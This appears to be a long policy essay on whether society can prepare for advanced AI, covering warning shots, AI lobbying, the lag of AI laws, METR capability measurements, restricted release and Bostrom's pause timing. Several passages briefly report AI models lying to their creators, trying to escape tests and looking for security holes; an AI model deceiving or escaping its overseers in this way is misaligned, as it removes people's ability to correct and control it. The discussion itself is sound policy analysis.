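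Even if Congress acted quickly, the readiness lag would be long. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law on the first day of the new Congress, those provisions would start in July 2028, two years after the break-in at Hugging Face.

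## When does visible danger fail to bring an adequate response?

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to act in response to a warning shot, an incident that reveals a serious danger without causing a catastrophe. Others have argued for years that governments won't, and the lack of a federal safety law after the incidents of 2026 gives them some support. Some of their arguments rest on a single episode, while others have much wider backing.

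### The debate over warning shots

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), treated COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. He looked at gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more contagious to study them. Nobody knows whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic, but such research could start another one. Banning it looked fairly easy, since governments fund much of the work and few researchers want to do it. AI looked harder to restrict, because it has enormous economic interests behind it and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares reasoned that if governments had done "approximately nothing" about gain-of-function research after millions of deaths, they would hardly manage to deal with AI.

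Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied under Soares's post that this was just one example, and that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Other readers suggested cases where governments had done well, including the destruction of most chemical weapons and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are the better counterexample, because governments have had much more reason to want them than to want gain-of-function research. One reader recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that a ban is easy when nobody really wants what it bans. That gives little reason to expect an easy ban on AI, because a great many people want it.

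The comparison is useful because failure at an easy task is some evidence about a hard one. But Soares's conclusion depends heavily on one policy in the first few years after one pandemic. By 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, as Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledge in a note to *Will there be warning shots?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement the same year, though it took more than three years to negotiate, lacks direct enforcement and does not include the United States. South Korea had reformed much more thoroughly after MERS. Governments seem to respond late and incompletely more often than they do nothing, but a late response may be little better than none when a technology changes within months.

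Some readers had never expected much from governments. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, mainly hoped a warning would change companies already sensitive to the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Thomas Larsen had a similar hope, but thought a warning shot had less than a 10 percent chance of happening. If one came, he gave an 80 percent chance that it would shift resources toward safety and, if it did, a 70 percent chance that the shift would be enough.

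Compared with Larsen, the forecaster Eli Lifland thought a warning was much more likely, at 75 percent, but much less useful. He gave a 50 percent chance that safety advocates would have a good plan, 35 percent that they could get it implemented, and 5 percent that it would then make the difference between disaster and success. If a warning happens, Larsen's figures imply a 56 percent chance that it works, and Lifland's imply less than 1 percent. Both wrote quickly and answered slightly different questions, but the gap is still large for two people who shared the same basic worry.

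The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected to the concept of a warning shot, arguing in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024) that it is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The essay's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so many people found them funny, and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. Similarly, some people see near misses in the Cold War as proof that nuclear war was close, while others see them as proof that the safeguards worked. After industrial accidents, investigators often find that staff had ignored earlier faults because nothing bad came of them, a pattern known as normalization of deviance.

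Gwern is right that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event, but that doesn't mean no event can persuade them. Aviation authorities collect pilots' reports of near misses and treat them as evidence of danger because the industry agreed beforehand that they should. Governments could do the same for AI by naming triggers in advance, as RAND's researchers recommended. Famous accident reports are also a skewed sample, because they leave out the crashes that timely repairs prevented.

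Yudkowsky and Soares argue that preparation has to come before the shock. They cite the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organized the attacks, but the United States went on to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and now had an opening. This is only one case, and an awkward one, since the prepared plan didn't fit the problem. The general claim has much better support than this example suggests. Legislators had bills on oil spills before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and on AI audits before the break-in at Hugging Face.

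They also describe a technical obstacle to correcting AI systems. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every component of the spacecraft. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. AI companies don't understand their models nearly as well, and usually respond to bad behavior by training a model until the behavior becomes rarer. Investigators can often reconstruct what an AI agent did, which may be enough to close a security hole, but they may still not know how to remove the tendency that led the agent to look for one.

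### What turns a warning into policy

Some advocates of a halt to frontier AI development have drawn up a checklist. On their account, an incident leads to effective policy only if it meets eight conditions:

1. It has to be likely to happen. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in 2015 without capable AI agents, so an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure easily qualifies.
2. It has to come while prevention is still possible. A severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while barely slowing AI developers.
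3. People have to feel it. A 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States, never reached the pipeline's controls, but it left drivers queuing for gasoline. The Ukrainian blackout was technically more serious but made little lasting impression outside the security community.
4. It has to be sudden. The US military has been developing Maven, an AI system that helps find targets, since 2017. It now has an estimated 80,000 users, but its spread never produced a single moment of alarm.
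5. It has to surprise people. Experts and films have predicted AI cyberattacks for years, so an ordinary one would change few minds.
6. People have to attribute it to AI. Researchers still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and proving that a chatbot had helped someone design a virus could be harder still.
7. It has to turn people against further AI development. Ukraine's General Staff credits military robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 percent, which is more likely to make other armies want them.
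8. A suitable policy has to be ready, with advocates in a position to promote it.

None of the scenarios examined would reliably bring an adequate response. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be sudden and horrifying, but people might never learn of AI's role, and governments would probably want more AI to develop vaccines. Even if an incident had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would have only a 17 percent chance of meeting them all.

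That arithmetic is probably too pessimistic, because the conditions tend to occur together. An incident that people feel strongly is more likely to surprise them. Requiring a backlash also makes sense only if an effective response must restrain AI development. That is true if a halt is the only adequate policy, but readiness includes the ability to limit harm by other means. Hospitals that secured their computers after an AI-assisted attack would be better prepared even if nobody turned against AI.

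Ozone depletion is a useful historical comparison. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the industry resisted wider rules for years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The protocol has since helped cut ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent from 1990 levels.

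The discovery of the ozone hole was surprising and alarming, and it came while governments could still act, but it only partly met two of the conditions. The hole had grown over several years, and scientists were still gathering evidence that CFCs had caused it when governments signed the treaty. Having a response ready helped most. The UN Environment Programme had already brought governments together on the issue, and DuPont, a major CFC producer, could profit from selling substitutes. AI developers have no comparable substitute for more capable models, so even a very clear warning would meet more industry resistance.

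### How visibility attracts money

The power that makes a capability frightening can also make people want it. In 1939 Albert Einstein, at the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard, warned President Roosevelt that a nuclear bomb might be possible. A reader of Soares's post pointed out that the US government listened to its scientists about this danger and responded by developing the weapon.

ChatGPT attracted heavy investment in generative AI. According to Stanford HAI's yearly index, private investment in the field reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, even though private investment in AI as a whole fell. Generative AI investment rose again in 2024, to $33.9 billion. That money pays for the next generation of systems, so a demonstration of new capabilities can shorten the time left to prepare for them.

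Lobbyists also responded quickly. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched US federal disclosures for lobbying on AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles.

| Year | Federal lobbyists working on these issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
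| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The number was flat for three years, then rose by two-thirds in ChatGPT's first full year, a much clearer break than the one in state AI laws. The number of clients also grew, from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025. The watchdog OpenSecrets separately counted 460 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023, almost three times as many as in 2022, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

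AI lobbying cost a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, 36 percent more than a year earlier, according to Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026). AI companies' spending rose sharply again in the third quarter, when stricter regulation seemed more likely, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

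Public expertise did not grow nearly as fast. In 2023, House committees had about half as many staff, across all subjects, as there were lobbyists working on AI, though those lobbyists also worked on other subjects. In 2025, companies and their trade groups hired 82 percent of AI lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady say the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their counts can't establish that, because lobbyists also arrive when regulation looks likely, and the White House had its own reasons for opposing new rules.

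Campaign money came later. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political network, launched in August 2025. By September 2026, AI developers and a few of their leaders and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a tracker that also includes money given directly to candidates and parties, counts over $207 million in industry contributions for the election cycle.

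The political network Leading the Future wants light regulation of AI, while a rival network, Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In June they fought over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, as Stan (2026) recounts in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to another Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November most of the Republicans whom either network had backed also lost. AI's visible progress attracted political money, but the money had a poor record of winning elections. Lobbying may well be more effective, since legislators can quietly weaken a bill that few voters will read.

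### Getting used to small incidents

Repeated small incidents may also come to seem normal. Yudkowsky and Soares recall people saying around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models later did both in laboratory tests, and by August 2025 the response had been "a collective shrug". They expect each further escape attempt to be less newsworthy than the last, until one succeeds.

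Military and police robots provide some support for this. Police use of drones to drop tear gas caused regional outrage in 2018 and again in 2024, but no lasting response. Reporters now often cover robot assaults in Ukraine as news about the defense industry. One reason may be that people get used to a gradual trend more easily than to a clear change from yes to no. In experiments by the cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people perceived climate change as having a greater impact when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a graph of gradually rising temperatures.

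Habituation is a plausible danger with AI, but the direct evidence for it is so far limited and mixed. In YouGov's polls, fear of human extinction from AI faded for a while after 2023, as one would expect from habituation, but then largely returned. Lawmakers' concern grew during the incidents of 2026. The earlier muted reaction to laboratory tests may not have been habituation, because people can reasonably discount a test that harms nobody. Showing habituation would require a series of similarly serious incidents, each followed by a smaller reaction than the one before.

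### Signals that come too late

By the time an AI is capable enough to convince everyone of the danger, there may be no time left to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that damage doesn't grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They also argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. Any AI that does cause a limited disaster is therefore likely to be much weaker, and people may blame the disaster on a terrorist, a careless company or a model that wasn't intelligent enough.

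This argument is strongest if AI goes quickly from harmless to unstoppable. A commenter in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* expected a more gradual path, in which AI employees embezzling money and AI soldiers deserting would show most people that there was a serious problem. *Preparing for a warning shot* concludes that the old assumption that there would be no meaningful warnings looks weaker now, partly because AI abilities are uneven. A model may be good enough at hacking to get out of a test but too poor at planning to stay hidden.

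The incidents of 2026 support the gradual view, since the models did real damage and people stopped them. But an early signal helps only if it convinces people while the worst danger is still further away than the readiness lag. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and most of the proposed SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. At that pace, a convincing warning would have to come almost three years before the danger. Existing emergency powers could greatly shorten that time.

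### When more visibility helps

Greater visibility is most likely to raise readiness when it reveals a specific danger that people can trace to AI, and when officials already have a draft law or the legal power to act. It also helps if companies can comply without giving up much. The ozone treaty had all these advantages, except that the cause had not been fully proven.

Visible capabilities can leave society less prepared for advanced AI when a system looks mainly useful or impressive. Investors then fund faster progress, companies hire lobbyists to protect what they have built, and users come to depend on a technology whose dangers they have never seen. Society may still be better prepared than it was before, but less prepared when advanced AI arrives than it would have been if those capabilities had not been visible.

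Suppose dangerous systems are five years away, and an impressive release brings them forward by one year. Preparation then has to go 25 percent faster for society to be equally ready when they arrive. If the systems are only two years away, the same one-year shift means preparation has to go twice as fast. The closer the danger is, the stronger the case for showing it through published tests or controlled demonstrations instead of a release, because these can alarm legislators without giving customers a new product. Even these can attract rivals if they mostly convince other developers that the capability is worth having.

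## Do institutions see the most capable systems in time?

Early evidence of a dangerous capability helps only if someone can act on it before the danger spreads. Recent AI laws give a fair idea of how long it takes to act, and tests of AI models show how much the models change in that time.

### The readiness lag in four AI laws

Most legislators first saw what language models could do when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Measured from that day, the readiness lag for four major AI laws ranges from 32 to 61 months. Other starting points are defensible. Counting from the GPT-3 paper of May 2020 would add 30 months to each figure, and counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would subtract three or four months.

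The nonprofit METR has the best long-running measure of how far AI advanced in the meantime. It pays skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and times them. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The hours measure how hard a task is for a person, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually works several times faster than a person does.

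| Rule | Capability visible (best time horizon) | Adopted | In effect (best time horizon) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Nov 2022 (about 6 minutes) | May 2024 | Aug 2025 (1 hour 50 minutes) | 32 months |
| EU powers to enforce those duties | Nov 2022 (about 6 minutes) | May 2024 | Aug 2026 (at least 16 hours) | 44 months |
| California's SB 53 | Nov 2022 (about 6 minutes) | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 (about 5 hours) | 37 months |
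| New York's RAISE Act | Nov 2022 (about 6 minutes) | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 (about 40 hours in Nov 2026) | 49 months |
| Illinois's yearly audits | Nov 2022 (about 6 minutes) | July 2026 | 2028 (perhaps 4 to 13 work weeks) | 61 months |

The 2022 figure is an estimate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Counting back at that rate from GPT-5, which reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, gives about 6 minutes, though ChatGPT was probably below the trend. The EU's duties began five days before GPT-5 came out, when Grok 4 was the leader, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The five-hour figure is for Claude Opus 4.5, which held the record in January 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview that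 March, it could establish only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, according to *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (The Decoder). By November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The 2028 range projects forward from that work-week figure, using both the 3.6-month doubling time and the older seven-month one.

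New York's row shows how the lag builds up. When the governor signed the RAISE Act, 37 months after ChatGPT's release, the best horizon was about five hours, or 50 times the 2022 estimate. The law then gave companies another year to prepare. By November 2026, more than a month before that year ended, the horizon had grown another eightfold to about 40 hours, roughly 400 times the 2022 estimate. The fiftyfold increase depends on the back-projected figure for 2022. The eightfold increase is more certain because METR measured models at both ends, though it changed its set of tasks in between.

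A model with a fiftyfold longer time horizon isn't necessarily fifty times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the early growth looks more impressive than it was. The length of the horizon is also less certain than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

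The measure may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times longer than the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the table describes progress on tasks whose results a computer can check, a narrow category that includes breaking into computers.

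A law can stay useful despite a long lag if its drafters word it generally. Safety plans and incident reports are as useful for a model with a 40-hour horizon as for one with a 5-hour horizon, perhaps more so. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues questioned 29 European policymakers, academics and other experts over two rounds in 2024. The experts largely agreed that enforcement will matter more than scope or technical details in keeping AI rules useful. The main drawback of the lag is therefore the period before anyone has to comply, plus, in Europe, the further year without enforcement.

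### Adaptation buffers

It matters less that institutions respond late if only a few organizations have the dangerous capability in the meantime. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an adaptation buffer. It runs from a capability's first appearance in the best models to its wide availability, and during it defenders know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do.

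The buffer exists because training the best model of the day costs more each year, while matching any fixed level of performance rapidly gets cheaper. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a gaming chip. A government can therefore monitor the most advanced developers, since there are few of them. Keeping a particular ability, such as engineering smallpox in a garage, away from everybody is much harder. More people could have that ability each year, and policing them all would become more intrusive and less effective.

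Toner would rather use the buffer to make attacks less harmful. Governments could help power companies rework their security, build the skills of the best models into ordinary defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She also thinks the buffer can be lengthened if developers delay wide access, or if researchers predict specific capabilities earlier so that preparation starts before the first model has them. Companies and researchers can act on forecasts too, and much of this work needs no legislation, so earlier prediction could still help even if institutions ignored every forecast, as the strong version of the claim about readiness supposes.

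Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a reasonable marker of wide availability, so the buffer can be estimated from how far they trail closed models. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months. The gap still seems to be a matter of months. These estimates rely on benchmarks, which may overstate what open models can do, so the practical delay could be somewhat longer.

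The shortest lag in the table is 32 months. With a three-month buffer, a criminal could download a model as capable as the one that prompted the law more than two years before the law took effect. Even a two-year buffer would run out eight months before the law took effect. The laws in the table mostly bind large developers, so they do little about someone who already has a copy of an open model.

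Toner acknowledges limits to her proposal. She doubts society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, or if somebody found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also excludes the risk that people lose control of AI. Societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than people. The buffer may not even be the relevant period for this risk, because a model could escape from the laboratory that built it before anyone else had a similar one.

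### What developers see first

Both measurements so far start when outsiders learn of a capability, and developers usually know earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT with a weaker model and seven months before it released GPT-4. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the best time horizon grows almost fourfold in seven months, so outsiders who learned of each model that late would have badly outdated information about the best models.

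In 2026 outsiders got an unusually close look at Anthropic's hidden progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data, and the dates on which each model became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that these dates are useful because they place a model that the company never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

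METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research. METR's most public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

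Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding unreleased internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, a small change given the uncertainty, but it made a lasting acceleration more plausible than a single jump. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized. A typical legislator, who follows the subject less closely, had surely underestimated it too.

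METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That reason suits Anthropic commercially, but it has some merit, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would make the danger worse. Publication would not have settled everything either, since METR says much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations. Readers must still trust METR's judgment on a matter they would normally want to check.

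A smaller discrepancy, between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, is more troubling. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research substantially, but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Competitors could have learned little from a franker public statement of Anthropic's uncertainty, so the defense of the redactions doesn't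 apply here.

Developers may not know exactly how capable their own systems are. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it had run out of sufficiently hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Letting inspectors into the laboratories would therefore narrow the gap between visible and actual capability but not close it.

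### Showing a capability without releasing it

How early an institution needs to see a capability depends on what it has to decide. Sarma and colleagues argue that security and safety measures should respond to demonstrated capability, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Policies on jobs and training can respond to effects that economists observe after deployment, such as layoffs and falling wages. But the programs that deliver this help have to exist beforehand, because improving unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work.

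This is a sensible division, and it weakens the case for general release as a way to inform governments. Release is most useful for showing economic effects, which emerge only when many people use a system. For security, officials need to see the model earlier, and far fewer people need access. Sarma and colleagues also warn against assuming that crossing a capability threshold will automatically trigger action. Somebody with authority has to see the result and care about it. Models have passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single such milestone changed policy dramatically.

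#### Restricted release

Anthropic tried restricted release with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous that it limited access and began a program worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. The people who saw the most of what the model could do were therefore those who could repair the software. This is close to what Toner recommends, and Anthropic did it without waiting for a law.

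The most substantial official reaction to Mythos Preview was probably the US executive order of 2 June. Its voluntary reviews reportedly focus on skill at cyberattacks, the danger Anthropic had described. The order may have had other causes, since hackers had already used AI to break into organizations' systems. If Mythos Preview did influence it, the government responded to a capability within months, even though the model had no general release and hardly any voters had used it.

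A serious weakness of restricted release is that outsiders have to rely on what the developer and its chosen partners report. Skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking benchmarks. If they were right, restricting one model protected less than it seemed to, because a rival could supply much the same ability. Defenders also had only a few months with the first model before Anthropic released the somewhat stronger Mythos 5 on 9 June.

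#### Government testing

Staff at the American and British institutes can examine a model before customers can use it, sometimes with fewer safeguards in place. Their work has led to at least some engineering changes, such as OpenAI's quick repair of its ChatGPT agent. It is harder to find a case where government testers persuaded a company to cancel a release.

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. The June order allows 30 days, which is long enough to find a security flaw but far shorter than a lag of 32 months or more. Testers usually share their results only with the company, so legislators may learn nothing from them. The EU's AI Office combines testing with legal power, but it has so few evaluators that it will have to choose carefully which models to test.

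#### Published evaluations

Anyone can read published evaluations, and specialists do change their minds because of them. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March she had concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. She now works at METR, so she is not a typical reader. There is little sign that such figures have directly changed a law or stopped a release.

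Their independence also has limits. For its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, though METR approved the final text. Publication can also be slow. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. Requiring publication within a few days, with redactions if necessary, would place little burden on developers.

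#### Mandatory incident reports

SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, and the RAISE Act will give them 72 hours to report one to New York. The EU has its own reporting requirement for models with systemic risk. Regulators see the reports first, and the public may see only summaries. These reporting requirements are too new for anyone to say confidently that one of them has changed a decision. The voluntary disclosures of summer 2026 suggest that they could matter, because subpoenas and lawsuits followed, and one company's admission was soon followed by others.

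A company can report an incident only after something has gone wrong, and only if it noticed. SB 53 partly makes up for this by also requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that covers systems the public has never seen. But the state receives the company's own assessment, and the discrepancy between Anthropic's two August reports shows how much can depend on a summary's wording.

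#### Briefings for lawmakers

A private demonstration can reach the person who makes the decision. Before President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, aides showed him fake AI images of himself and his dog, and he learned how software could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president was impressed and alarmed. Reed also said that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which added to his worries. This is decent evidence that demonstrations influence politicians, but it also raises the question of how well politicians distinguish demonstrations from fiction.

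Lawmakers can rarely check what a company tells them, and if a briefing is secret, they can't cite it to persuade colleagues or voters. Congress can demand more, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's public report. A committee could review that evidence in private to avoid helping competitors, but it would need staff who understood it, and congressional committees are short of such people.

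#### Crisis exercises

Officials who take part in an exercise find out what they would be unable to do in a real crisis, but they may not fix the problems afterward. In 2019 the US health department ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion, about an influenza pandemic that began in China. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge and found that the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. The department had a draft report on these problems that October, but most of them remained when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

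An older exercise, Eligible Receiver, was more effective. In this unannounced test in June 1997, a National Security Agency team broke into the Pentagon's networks with publicly available tools. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint task force to defend its networks, although a real intrusion that February had also pushed it to act. Unlike Crimson Contagion, in which officials had to imagine a virus, Eligible Receiver used an existing capability against systems that its audience was responsible for. A government could do the same with AI by letting a trusted team use an unreleased model to attack an isolated copy of an agency's network while the agency's leaders watch.

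## Is a year of delay worth more before or after capabilities are visible?

A year of delay may do far more good at one stage of AI development than at another. AI laws have taken 32 months or more to come into effect, so extra time could help at any stage, but delay also has drawbacks. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence examines this trade-off in detail, though mostly for researchers in laboratories rather than for governments.

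### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom counts only people alive today and compares how long they can expect to live with and without superintelligence. Without it, he assumes the average person has 40 years left. If it arrives safely, he assumes medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching at once gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching, unless the chance that AI kills everyone is above 97 percent.

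Launching later may be better than either, because safety researchers can use the time. How much they achieve in a year depends on what they have to work with. In what Bostrom calls Phase 1, AGI doesn't exist yet. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they don't know the design of the system that will matter most, so he assumes moderate progress. Phase 2 begins when developers could deploy AGI but hold it back, and it has four parts:

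- **2a (weeks to months):** Progress is very rapid, because researchers can finally probe the real system and try out ways of overseeing it.
- **2b (about a year):** Progress is still fast, with AI helping, but the easiest problems are gone.
- **2c (several years):** Progress falls back to roughly the Phase 1 rate.
- **2d (indefinitely):** Only slow, fundamental research remains.

Bostrom then looks for the launch date that gives people the most expected life, adjusting for quality of life and giving distant years less weight. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best pause after AGI becomes available lasts a few months to a few years. In many cases developers should also hurry through Phase 1 to reach the productive months sooner.

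A fixed launch date makes less sense if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by another fifth, and launch sooner if it passes and later if it fails. The tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends on whether the people who decide about the launch are willing and able to act on the results.

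That point concerns institutions, but the equations otherwise have no variable for laws, agencies or voters. Their rates of progress describe technical safety. The phases also depend on whether AGI exists, not on whether outsiders have seen it, so a developer could go through the whole burst of safety progress in secret while legislators learned nothing.

### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom turns to institutions near the end of the paper, where he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. Campaigners lose credibility if nobody heeds their call for a pause and no catastrophe follows. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while large models are on hold, so AI jumps ahead when the pause ends and society misses the chance to get used to weaker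 systems first. This last worry relies on OpenAI's premise that people adapt by living with the technology.

However, Bostrom concedes that even a failed campaign might raise money for safety research or get the world to prepare more seriously.

He also compares three ways of pausing. A leading developer can pause until a rival catches up. This requires no new regulator and the pause ends automatically, but current leads are only a few months long. A government can impose a longer moratorium, but this risks driving the work into the military or burdening it with excessive paperwork. An international ban could last longest and might be the hardest to end.

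Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to outlast its purpose if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a popular movement against AI forces it on them. A visible danger, such as a frightening incident, is more likely than a technical report to get a moratorium passed, but it is also more likely to produce a popular movement that would keep the moratorium in place too long.

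### The same reasoning applied to readiness

The calculation below applies the trade-off in Bostrom's model to readiness. It is an original and much simpler illustration, and none of its results are his.

Let P be the chance that the arrival of advanced AI ends in catastrophe, given how ready society is on that day. Growing readiness reduces P at a rate of r a year. Meanwhile people face a background hazard of m a year. If society waits t years before advanced AI arrives, the chance of a good outcome is

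V = (1 − P) × e^(−mt), where P = P₀ × e^(−rt)

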